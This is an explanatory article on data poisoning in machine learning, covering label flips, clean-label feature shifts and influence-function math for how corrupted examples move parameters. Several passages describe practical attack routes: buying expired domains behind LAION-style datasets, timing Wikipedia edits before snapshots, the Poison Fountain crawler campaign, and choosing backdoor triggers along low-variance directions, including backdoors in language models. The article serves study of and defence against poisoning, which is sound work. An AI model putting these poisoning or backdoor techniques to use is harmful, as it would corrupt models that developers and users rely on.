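# Data poisoning: how random noise, label flips and targeted feature shifts change what a model learns, and what limits them

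## What data poisoning is and how corruptions differ

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model performs worse or behaves as an attacker wants. It happens during training, unlike evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input and leaves the model unchanged. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated detection signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Accidental errors in the data affect a model through the same calculations as deliberate ones, so the study of poisoning covers both.

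### From examples to parameters

A linear spam filter, for example, represents each email as a vector $x$ that counts how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs. These counts are the email's features. Its label $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The filter has one weight per word, and these weights form the parameter vector $\theta$. The filter multiplies each count by its weight and adds the results to get the score $\theta \cdot x$. If the score is positive, the email goes to the spam folder.

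Nobody sets the weights by hand. A training program looks for the weights with the smallest average loss over the $n$ emails it has:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the filter does on one email. A common choice is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x})$, which is near zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and grows as the score moves further in the wrong direction. The program starts with arbitrary weights, works out which small change to them would lower each email's loss, applies the average of those changes, and repeats until the average loss stops falling. A spam message containing "prize" raises that word's weight, while a legitimate message containing "meeting" lowers the weight of "meeting".

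Each email enters the sum with the same share, $1/n$, wherever it came from. If fifty of them are fakes, the fakes push too, and the program settles on the weights that best fit real and fake mail together. So whoever alters the examples alters the parameters, without ever touching the program or the machine it runs on. (How far the weights move has a formula, built from those same pushes.)

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2008 attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter. SpamBayes estimates the evidence of each word from counts instead of minimising a loss, but poisoning has the same kind of effect on its word scores. The attacker sends spam full of words that occur in legitimate email, and these messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam. The filter then associates ordinary business vocabulary with spam and starts filtering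 out the victim's legitimate email.

### How bad data gets in

Much data corruption happens without an attacker. Annotators misread things or click the wrong button, and people report newsletters they once signed up for as spam. For deliberate corruption, Goldblum and colleagues distinguish two routes. An attacker can send corrupted examples straight to a system that collects them, such as a spam filter or a chatbot, or leave them on the web for a data-harvesting program to find. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the well-known case of the first route. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that Tay learned offensive statements from conversations with its users.

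For some datasets, an attacker can poison web data without having to guess what a crawler will pick up. LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, contains only a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When a domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and serve a different image from the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that for 60 US dollars they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, or the same share of a similar list called COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already expired.

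The researchers bought a few domains from each of ten datasets and answered every request with "not found", so they poisoned nothing. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have corrupted. To test whether such corruption would affect a model, they trained one on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had swapped 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions alone. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a picture chosen beforehand. They also looked for evidence that anyone had already bought domains to poison the datasets and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

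Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it and the snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can work out when the program will reach a given article and edit it just before. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but by then the program has already copied the edit.

For datasets distributed as lists of image addresses, the proposed remedy is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of every image so that downloaders can reject any that has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted it. However, the check also rejects images that have only been harmlessly resized, and by August 2022 some 183 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals.

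Since January 2026, an open campaign called Poison Fountain has also been trying to feed bad data to web crawlers. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and the links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its stated purpose, "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and reports one member's claim that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. It was not known then how many sites were taking part or how easily AI developers could filter the material out. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing movement, though growing interest is not evidence that any model has been damaged. Such stories usually mention that 250 documents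 are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, according to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026), but planting a backdoor is a much narrower aim than making a model worse at everything.

### What changes, who chooses it, and to what end

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by whether they alter the label, the input, or both. A label flip gives a real example the wrong label, such as when an ordinary invoice goes into the training set unchanged but marked as spam. Clean-label poisoning alters only the features, so each example still looks correctly labelled. An attacker may have to use this method because they can't control the labels. In NIST's example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, but antivirus software assigns the label. The person who bought expired domains likewise controlled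 the pictures but not their captions.

Corruption that leaves the labels alone is also hard to see, whereas a careful reader can spot a mislabeled example, such as an invoice marked as spam. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected data produced by 16 attacks. They missed over 86% of the poisons that altered features and kept the labels, a performance close to guessing.

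Corruptions also differ in how the bad examples are chosen. They may be random, like an annotator's mistakes, or an attacker may choose them, either without having seen the data or after studying it. In the attack on SpamBayes, an attacker who has a sample of the victim's legitimate mail copies its word frequencies, and one who doesn't uses a dictionary instead. Carlini and colleagues note that large neural networks tolerate a lot of random label noise, but tiny amounts of adversarial data can cause specific mistakes.

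Knowing the model also helps an attacker. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes attackers who have only the training data, those who also know the target model and training procedure, and those who have all of this plus the test data. Existing attacks that used only the training data were weak and often failed against deep networks.

In theory, seeing the actual training set helps an attacker less than one might expect. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compared an attacker who inspects the sample before corrupting it with one who must choose the corruption without seeing the sample. They proved that any learning method that withstands the blind attacker can be made to withstand the informed one by collecting a much larger sample and running the method on a random part of it, because the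 informed attacker cannot tell which examples will be used. They conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness.

This result is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, the larger sample grows as the fourth power of the original, so a method that needs a thousand examples could require up to about a trillion, and Blanc and Valiant also show that some increase is unavoidable. Second, their blind attacker still knows the learning method and the population from which the examples come, which is more than a spammer with only a dictionary knows.

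Finally, corruptions differ in aim. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower overall accuracy, and NIST points out that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it. Other attackers want the model to get one chosen input wrong, such as a single email from a competitor, and to behave normally otherwise. A backdoor falls between these in scope. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples, and the model later misjudges any input that contains it. In the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, in 2017, the attackers used a small patch as the trigger, adding it to some training pictures and changing those pictures' labels to a class they chose. Accuracy on clean inputs stays high in both single-input and backdoor attacks, so a test on clean data does not reveal them.

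One of these properties of a corruption does not determine the others. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026), for example, studies data with clean features and some corrupt responses (the numerical counterpart of labels), where the corruption may or may not depend on the features. The SpamBayes attack changes features, is indiscriminate, and works whether or not the attacker can see the victim's mail. Poison Fountain is also indiscriminate, and its organisers cannot see the rest of a developer's training data.

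### The corrupted fraction

The corrupted fraction, $\varepsilon$, is the share of all training examples that are bad. Fifty bad emails in a training set of 1,000 make $\varepsilon = 5\%$. Some papers instead use the ratio of bad examples to clean ones, which here is 50/950, or about 5.3%. In general, this ratio is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The difference is trivial for small attacks but grows with $\varepsilon$. If half the examples are bad, the first measure is 50% and the second is 100%.

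Statisticians, who were studying corrupted samples long before anyone spoke of poisoning, call the clean examples inliers and the corrupted ones outliers. Their oldest model of the problem, due to Peter Huber, only adds outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, write it as a mixture,

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)X + \varepsilon N,$$

where $X$ is the clean distribution and $N$ is whatever the attacker likes. Every email that arrives has probability $\varepsilon$ of coming from the attacker's generator, and the attacker fixes the generator without seeing the clean mail. Let him look at the clean examples first and then add his own, and the result is what security researchers commonly mean by data poisoning, as *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) points out.

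In the strong contamination model, the attacker inspects all $n$ examples and replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of his choice with anything he likes. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that this is harder to withstand than Huber's model because the attacker sees the data and can remove points as well as add them.

An attacker who can remove examples as well as add them can do more damage. Suppose that ten of 1,000 emails contain the phrase "wire transfer" and all ten are spam. If an attacker adds ten legitimate-looking emails containing the phrase, the evidence is evenly split and the filter's weight for the phrase drops to around zero. If he instead replaces the ten originals with his own, the only evidence left links the phrase to legitimate email. Both attacks corrupt about 1% of the data. Some attackers can only delete examples. *On the Sample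 Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats them separately, but notes that an attacker who can replace examples can imitate both one who deletes and one who adds.

The corruption model that fits depends on how the attacker reaches the training data. A spammer can only add examples, while someone who buys expired domains can replace existing entries, but only those whose domains are for sale. Guarantees proved against replacement cover both attackers, but a guarantee proved under Huber's model, in which the attacker adds examples without seeing the clean data, may not hold against either.

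### Direction and length

The corrupted fraction measures what share of the examples are bad, not where they lie. Diakonikolas and Kane note that a single outlier can move an ordinary average as far as the attacker likes if it is far enough away. Describing what corruption does to a model requires the geometry of the parameter vector.

Suppose the spam filter uses only two words, "prize" and "meeting", and training on clean mail gives $\theta = (2, -1.5)$. This vector has length $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$. Its direction alone determines which emails score above zero, while its length determines how confident the filter is when the score is converted into a probability of spam with the usual formula, $1/(1+e^{-\theta\cdot x})$. An email that says "prize" twice scores 4, which gives a 98% probability. Halving the vector to $(1, -0.75)$ lowers the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. The email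 still counts as spam, but a filter that deletes only emails with at least a 95% probability of spam would now let it through.

Now suppose that poisoning turns the vector into $(2, 1.5)$. Its length is still 2.5, but it is now at an angle of about 74 degrees to the clean vector, and the score of an email with the single word "meeting" goes from $-1.5$ to $+1.5$. This is rotation, where the angle between the learned vector and the clean one grows. Shrinkage means that the learned vector's length along the clean vector falls. Both can happen at once, as they do here, where the length along the clean vector falls from 2.5 to 0.7 while the total length stays the same. Cinà and colleagues illustrate indiscriminate poisoning with a similar rotation, in which the attacker tilts the boundary of a linear street-sign classifier until stop signs are classified as speed limits.

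Random noise is corruption with no pattern, such as gibberish emails or labels flipped by chance, and the corrupted examples push the model's weights in the same direction only by chance. In a targeted shift, the features of the corrupted examples all move in one chosen direction, whether or not their labels change. "Targeted" here describes the shape of the corruption, whereas a "targeted attack" in the security literature is one aimed at chosen inputs. The SpamBayes attack is a targeted shift because every poisoned message draws on the same vocabulary of legitimate mail. Label flips can act like either kind, depending on whether the flipped emails have words in common, since flipping a label leaves an email's features unchanged.

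## How corrupted examples move the learned parameters

### The difference between two averages

One of the simplest ways to learn a parameter vector is to average the examples in each class and subtract one average from the other. Suppose two features describe each email, each measured relative to its overall average, so values can be negative. Spam averages $(1,0)$ and legitimate mail averages $(-1,0)$. The learned vector is $\theta = (1,0) - (-1,0) = (2,0)$. An email $x$ with a positive score $\theta\cdot x$ is closer to the spam average.

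Now let the emails arrive in pairs, one from each class, with a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs corrupted. Call the clean vector $v$, and let $u$ be the vector that the corrupted pairs would give on their own. An average gives every example the same weight, so the learned vector is

$$\theta = (1-\varepsilon)\,v + \varepsilon\,u.$$

This is exact for any $\varepsilon$. The corruption replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean vector with the same share of $u$, so the damage depends on the direction and length of $u$.

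If the corrupted pairs are gibberish centred on the origin, $u$ is zero. At $\varepsilon = 20\%$ the learned vector is $(1.6, 0)$, which is shorter than before but points the same way. The result is the same if the gibberish is centred on another point, as long as both halves of each pair share that centre, because the subtraction cancels it out. With a finite number of pairs, the cancellation is only approximate. For 200 corrupted pairs out of 1,000, whose differences have a standard deviation of 2 in each coordinate, the error in the learned vector is typically about 0.03 per coordinate, which tilts it by about one degree.

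Swapping the labels within a pair reverses its difference, so $u = (-2,0)$ and the learned vector is $(1.2, 0)$. A swapped pair shrinks the learned vector twice as much as a gibberish pair does, because it replaces a clean pair's contribution with an equal one in the opposite direction. In general, swapping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs gives a learned vector of $(1-2\varepsilon)v$. At 50% the vector is zero, and beyond that it reverses, so the filter sends legitimate mail to the spam folder.

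In a targeted shift, the corrupted pairs all point in another direction, say $u = (0,2)$, and the result is $(1.6, 0.4)$. The component along the clean vector is the same as with gibberish, but the vector also rotates by 14 degrees.

| Corrupted pairs | $u$ | Learned vector at 20% | Learned vector at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patternless | $(0,0)$ | $(1.6, 0)$: 80% of the length | $(1.2, 0)$: 60% of the length |
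| Labels swapped | $(-2,0)$ | $(1.2, 0)$: 60% of the length | $(0.4, 0)$: 20% of the length |
| Shifted toward $(0,2)$ | $(0,2)$ | $(1.6, 0.4)$: rotated 14° | $(1.2, 0.8)$: rotated 34° |

When $u$ is perpendicular to $v$, the tangent of the rotation angle is $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{|u|}{|v|}$, so an attacker can make up for a small $\varepsilon$ with a long $u$. At 20%, pairs that point to $(0,8)$ give $(1.6, 1.6)$, a rotation of 45 degrees. Shrinkage increases the rotation. Pairs that point to $(-2,2)$ combine a swap with a shift, and at 20% they give $(1.2, 0.4)$, a rotation of 18 degrees, compared with 14 degrees for the shift alone.

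### When length matters

Only the direction of $\theta$ decides which emails score above zero, so all the vectors in the first two rows of the table classify every email as $(2,0)$ does. Rotating $\theta$ can change how an email is classified. For example, an email at $(0.5, -3)$ scores $+1$ under the clean vector and $-0.4$ under $(1.6, 0.4)$, so it moves from the spam folder to the inbox.

Rotating the vector can reduce overall accuracy only slightly. If each class is normally distributed around its average with variance 1 in every direction, the clean vector classifies 84.1% of emails correctly. A rotation of 14 degrees lowers this to 83.4%, and one of 34 degrees lowers it to 79.7%.

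The vector's length matters when the score itself is used. In regression the score is the prediction, so a vector at 80% of its proper length gives predictions that are 20% too small. In classification, length affects confidence. With the normally distributed classes above and equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the clean vector gives exactly the right probabilities, and an email at $(1,0)$ has an 88% chance of being spam. The filter's estimate falls to 83% with 20% gibberish, 77% with 20% swaps, and 60% with 40% swaps.

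Vector length also matters in language-model steering, where developers strengthen or weaken a behaviour by adding a vector, the difference between two averages, to a model's internal activations. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* that random corruption and swapped labels mostly shrink this vector, while coordinated corruption rotates it. They also found that retuning the length can undo much of the shrinkage.

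Rescaling has a limit because it also magnifies any error that did not shrink with the vector. An error of 0.1 in the second coordinate tilts $(2,0)$ by about 3 degrees but tilts $(0.4,0)$ by about 14, and stretching the vector back to length 2 does not change that angle. Heavy label swapping can therefore rotate the vector as well as shrink it, because sampling error becomes large relative to the remaining signal.

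### The same calculation for any smooth loss

Most training programs minimise an average loss instead of subtracting averages. The corrupted loss is still a mixture,

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{bad}}(\theta),$$

but its minimum is usually not the same mixture of the two separate minima. To find out where it goes, start at $\theta_0$, the minimum of the clean loss. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, is zero there for the clean examples. For the corrupted ones it usually isn't. Write the difference as

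$$g = \nabla L_{\text{bad}}(\theta_0) - \nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_0).$$

At $\theta_0$ the gradient of the mixture is $\varepsilon g$, so training moves the parameters by some amount $\delta$ until the gradient is zero again. How far they have to go depends on the curvature $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss. A small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. The new minimum is therefore where $H\delta + \varepsilon g = 0$, which gives

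$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g.$$

With a single parameter, this is slope divided by curvature. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that the error is of order $\varepsilon^2$ if both losses are smooth enough to equal their Taylor series near $\theta_0$ and the clean loss curves upward in every direction there. The corrupted distribution must also stay the same as $\varepsilon$ changes.

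The formula is exact for a learner that computes the difference between two averages. This learner minimises half the squared distance between $\theta$ and the difference within each pair. The curvature of this loss is the identity matrix and $g = v - u$, so the shift is $\varepsilon(u - v)$, the same as in the mixture formula.

Statisticians know this calculation as the influence function. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to trace a model's predictions back to individual training examples. In their version, replacing one example $z$ out of $n$ with another, $z'$, moves the parameters by about

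$$-\tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}\big(\nabla\ell(z') - \nabla\ell(z)\big).$$

The two examples can differ as much as one likes, including in their labels. The derivation never edits one email into the other. It moves weight gradually from the old email to the new one, and a weight of $1/n$ is small in a large dataset. (A sufficiently extreme email can still cause trouble, as a later example shows.)

The total shift from all $\varepsilon n$ replaced examples is again $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is now the average gradient of the inserted examples minus that of the removed ones. The formula also covers an attacker who chooses which examples to delete. Clean gradients cancel over the whole training set but may not cancel over ten "wire transfer" emails, so deleting those ten can move the weights even if the attacker inserts nothing.

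For the logistic loss, the gradient of one example is $-p\,y\,x$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. A spam message that the filter already rates at 98% has $p = 0.02$, so another copy of it would hardly change the parameters. If someone flips its label, $p$ becomes 0.98 and the gradient reverses direction. The flip changes the gradient by exactly $y\,x$ whatever the model's confidence, because the two values of $p$ always add up to one. To first order, the effect of a flip therefore depends only on the email's features, its original label and $H$.

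### Directions in which clean data varies little

Because of the factor $H^{-1}$, the same gradient difference moves the parameters much farther in some directions than in others. Suppose a linear regression has two uncorrelated, zero-mean features with variances 4 and 0.25. If the loss is half the squared error, $H$ is diagonal with these variances as its entries. If the corrupted examples produce a gradient difference of $g = (-1,-1)$, then at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the first weight moves by $0.01/4 = 0.0025$ and the second by $0.01/0.25 = 0.04$, sixteen times as far.

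Clean examples hold a weight in place only if their losses depend on it. In a spam filter, changing the weight of a common word alters the scores of thousands of clean emails and raises their losses. If a word occurs in only three clean emails, they do very little to hold its weight in place. Koh and Liang describe $H^{-1}$ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

They also tested whether $H^{-1}$ matters in practice, using a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given test 7, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap. Many of the 7s turned out to be harmful once the term was included.

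In a linear model, however, corrupted examples can change the weight of a low-variance feature only if they contain that feature, because each example's gradient is a multiple of its own features. Backdoor attackers add such a feature, the trigger, to the examples they corrupt. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) and *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) both find that the best trigger lies along the direction in which clean data varies least.

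If clean data does not vary in some direction, $H$ has no inverse, and the weight in that direction can change a great deal, limited only by a penalty on large weights if the program uses one. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a poisoned example lying entirely in such a direction leaves an optimal linear model's predictions on clean data unchanged.

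### Why the clean loss rises slowly at first

At $\theta_0$ the clean loss is flat, so a small step away from it costs almost nothing. The first term that matters is the curvature term, $\frac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Putting in $\delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}g$ gives

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_\varepsilon) - L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_0) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} g.$$

So the parameters move in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the clean loss rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove that any smooth measure of clean performance with a minimum at $\theta_0$ also rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. If $G$ is the curvature of that measure, the rise is $\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}g^\top H^{-1}GH^{-1}g$.

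At $\varepsilon = 2\%$, the pairs that point to $(0,2)$ shift the learned vector by $(-0.04, 0.04)$. This raises the clean loss by 0.0016 and moves the score of an email at $(0,5)$ by 0.2. At 1%, the loss increase is a quarter as large, 0.0004, but the score change is half as large, 0.1. As the corrupted fraction falls, the effect on the average loss therefore shrinks much faster than the effect on a particular email's score. This helps an attacker who is targeting one email and wants to avoid detection.

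The squared law assumes that $\theta_0$ minimizes the measured loss. If training stops early, or if the test emails differ from the training emails, the measured loss has a slope at $\theta_0$ and its change begins with a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. This term can have either sign, so a little corruption may lower the measured loss. In language-model pre-training, Halder and colleagues measured non-integer powers of $\varepsilon$, which this smooth calculation cannot produce even with the linear term.

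### Where the approximation fails

**Large or extreme corruption.** The first-order formula uses only the curvature of the clean data, so it can overestimate the effect of a corrupted example that adds a lot of curvature. Suppose a regression through the origin has one feature, 99 clean examples whose squared features average 1, and a clean slope of 2. A corrupted example with $x = 10$ and $y = 0$ is then added. Its gradient at the clean slope is $x(\theta x - y) = 200$, so the formula predicts a shift of $-0.01 \times 200 = -2$, which would reduce the slope to zero. The actual slope after retraining is 0.995, because the new example adds slightly more curvature than the 99 clean ones combined, which roughly halves its effect.

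A more accurate approximation, called a Newton step, replaces $H$ with the curvature of the mixture, $(1-\varepsilon)H + \varepsilon H_{\text{bad}}$. It is exact for squared error, and here it gives a shift of $-2/1.99 = -1.005$. The simpler formula therefore works only when $\varepsilon H_{\text{bad}}$ is small compared with $H$, and even one corrupted example in a hundred can make it too large.

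The formula makes the opposite error when it starts from the poisoned model and estimates the effect of removing the example. It predicts that the slope will recover by 0.5 instead of the actual 1.005, because the curvature at the poisoned model includes the example's own contribution. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by dividing the estimate by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature in its own direction. In the regression $h$ is about 0.5, so the correction roughly doubles the estimate and makes it exact.

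They compared the two formulas on logistic regressions for images, sound and spam, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The usual formula typically underestimated the effect of the removal, particularly when the model had nearly as many parameters as training examples, or more. The corrected formula came close to the result of actual retraining. The same happened when they added a picture of a car labelled as a truck and estimated the effect of removing it. An audit that relies on the usual formula can therefore underrate the examples it is meant to find. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) also reports that first-order estimates systematically understate the effect of highly influential points and of sets of points, even in linear models.

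For larger groups, influence functions predict the ranking of effects better than their size. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data from five datasets. To make the approximation as inaccurate as they could, they chose examples that resembled each other or affected a prediction in the same way. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small, sometimes by a lot. They could not prove that such correlations hold in general, and they constructed counterexamples. Newton steps were much more accurate than influence functions.

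**Corrupted examples that change with $\varepsilon$.** The expansion assumes that the corrupted examples stay fixed as their share shrinks, but an attacker can change them. If he doubles the length of $u$ each time he halves the number of corrupted pairs, then $\varepsilon u$ stays the same, and the shift does not go to zero with $\varepsilon$.

Clipping large values stops this, but it can change the power law. Halder and colleagues analyse a learner that clips every value at a level $\tau$, when the clean data contains rare large values that matter. Clipping introduces an error of about $\tau^{-\beta}$ into the clean average, and poison placed near the limit adds about $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. Raising the limit reduces the first error but increases the second, and the two balance when $\tau$ is about $\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$. The parameters then shift in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$,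 and the clean loss rises as the square of the shift. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the shift scales as $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the loss as $\varepsilon$. Reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% then only halves the shift, whereas under the first-order formula it would fall to a quarter.

**Neural networks.** The loss of a neural network usually has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) drew attention to how unreliable the formula is in this setting. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the causes and found that treating the change as linear was a minor one. Three others mattered more:

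- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, whereas the formula describes a small move from the current one.
- In practice people add a constant to the curvature so that they can invert it, which favours parameters close to the old ones.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so retraining changes the model partly because it trains for longer.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula estimates how the model would change if it had to stop fitting one example while keeping its other predictions much the same, which differs from what people usually want to estimate.

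Differentiating through the actual training run can still predict the effect of changing the data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, then calculated exactly how the final model responds to the weight of each example. They repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data and compared predicted with actual losses. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For instruction-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Predictions got worse when they removed 20%, because the model's response to the data weights is nonlinear. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not. The experiments removed examples at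 random, which is a less demanding test than deliberately designed poison.

When the starting point and data order vary, training runs can end with different parameters, so corruption does not move a single vector. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and study how an example changes that distribution. In a small regression problem, removing one example barely changed the average prediction at a test point but made predictions vary much more between training runs. Comparing average parameters or predictions would miss such an effect. They also derive the influence formula as a limit of differentiating through a long training run, without assuming a single minimum, which may help explain why it works in networks as often as it does.

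A quadratic approximation of the loss also stays accurate for longer late in training than early on. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens (word fragments). At every tenth of the run, they replaced the loss with a quadratic and continued training on that. From the checkpoint at 90%, the quadratic predicted the fall in the true loss to within a tenth for another 8% to 10% of the run. From the checkpoints at 10% and 20%, it did so for at most 0.3%. They used ordinary, unpoisoned web text, but the formula $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$ relies on the same kind of quadratic, so it should predict the effect of corrupted text much better when that text appears late in training than when it appears early.

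## Random noise and random label errors

### Labels flipped by chance

Swapping the labels in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the email pairs shortened the learned vector to $(1-2\varepsilon)v$ without turning it. Independent mistakes give the same factor. Suppose each label $y$ flips with probability $\rho$, whatever the email contains, so that the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$ is $\rho$ on average. The observed label $\tilde y$ is $y$ with probability $1-\rho$ and $-y$ with probability $\rho$, so its expected value is $(1-\rho)y - \rho y = (1-2\rho)y$. The features stay as they were, which gives

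$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y\,x] = (1-2\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[y\,x].$$

The mean of the label times the features therefore shrinks but keeps its direction, as it did with swapped pairs. The derivation assumes that the flips do not depend on the features, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

A learner that uses the labels only through this mean will classify every email the same way with or without the noise. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, study one such learner. It minimises what they call the unhinged loss, $1 - y\,\theta\cdot x$. This is the hinge loss of support vector machines, $\max(0, 1 - y\,\theta\cdot x)$, without the floor at zero. Since a straight line has no minimum, they add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}|\theta|^2$, and the solution is

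$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[y\,x].$$

With equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails, this is the difference between the two class averages, up to scale. Flips multiply it by $1-2\rho$, so every score keeps its sign.

Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that, up to scaling and shifting, no other convex loss is robust in the strong sense that flips never change which of two classifiers has the lower average loss. This requires the losses for the two possible labels to add up to a constant, which two convex functions can do only if both are straight lines. Squared error is robust in a weaker sense. Its solution is $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]^{-1}\mathbb{E}[yx]$, and flips scale down only the second factor, so the solution shrinks but keeps its direction.

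These results describe averages over unlimited data. With finite data, shrinkage makes sampling error relatively larger, so a learner needs about $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many examples to keep the same angular error. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped, 25 times at 40%, and 2,500 times at 49%.

### Three points that defeat the logistic loss

Most training programs use the logistic loss or something like it. For these losses, Long and Servedio (2010) proved a much worse result in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*. Their theorem covers boosting, which combines many simple rules into a weighted vote, with convex losses that fall toward zero as the score moves in the right direction. For any such loss and any nonzero flip rate, there is a simple dataset that the learner classifies well without noise but with no better than 50% accuracy once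 labels flip. This holds even if the program stops early or limits the sum of the absolute weights.

Van Rooyen and colleagues present the counterexample as three points in the plane, all labeled $+1$. A quarter of the data is at $(1,0)$, a quarter at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$ and half at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The vector $(1,0)$ classifies all three correctly.

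Suppose $\gamma = 0.05$, the loss is logistic, and the flip rate is 10%. Nine labels in ten are positive at each point, so the loss at each is lowest when its score is $\log 9$, about 2.2. No single weight vector gives all three points this score. A first weight of 2.2 suits $(1,0)$ but contributes only 0.11 to the other two scores, so the second weight has to supply the rest. The point $(0.05, 0.25)$ needs a large positive second weight, and $(0.05, -0.05)$ needs a large negative one. Changing the second weight affects the score at $(0.05, 0.25)$ five times as much, which more than makes up for that point having half as many examples. The loss is lowest at about $\theta = (2.92, 3.54)$. The score at $(0.05, -0.05)$ is then $-0.03$, so the model misclassifies that point, which accounts for half the data.

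This would not happen with clean labels, because no score would be too high and training could keep raising the first weight. The flipped labels at $(1,0)$ stop the weight from rising, since each adds a loss roughly equal to the score at that point.

The construction depends on the classifier having no constant term, because a classifier with one could label every example positive. The theorem also allows a different dataset for each loss and flip rate, so it doesn't show that random label flips will do this much harm on ordinary data.

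### Why strong regularisation helps, and what it costs

A strong penalty on $|\theta|^2$ keeps $\theta$ short and all the scores close to zero. Any smooth loss is nearly a straight line over such a short range, so the learner almost minimises the unhinged loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that as $\lambda$ grows, the direction of the solution approaches that of the unhinged solution for every twice-differentiable loss that Long and Servedio's theorem covers. For the hinge loss, the two solutions are identical when $\lambda$ is at least the squared length of the longest feature vector, because no score can then exceed 1 and the loss is never clipped at zero.

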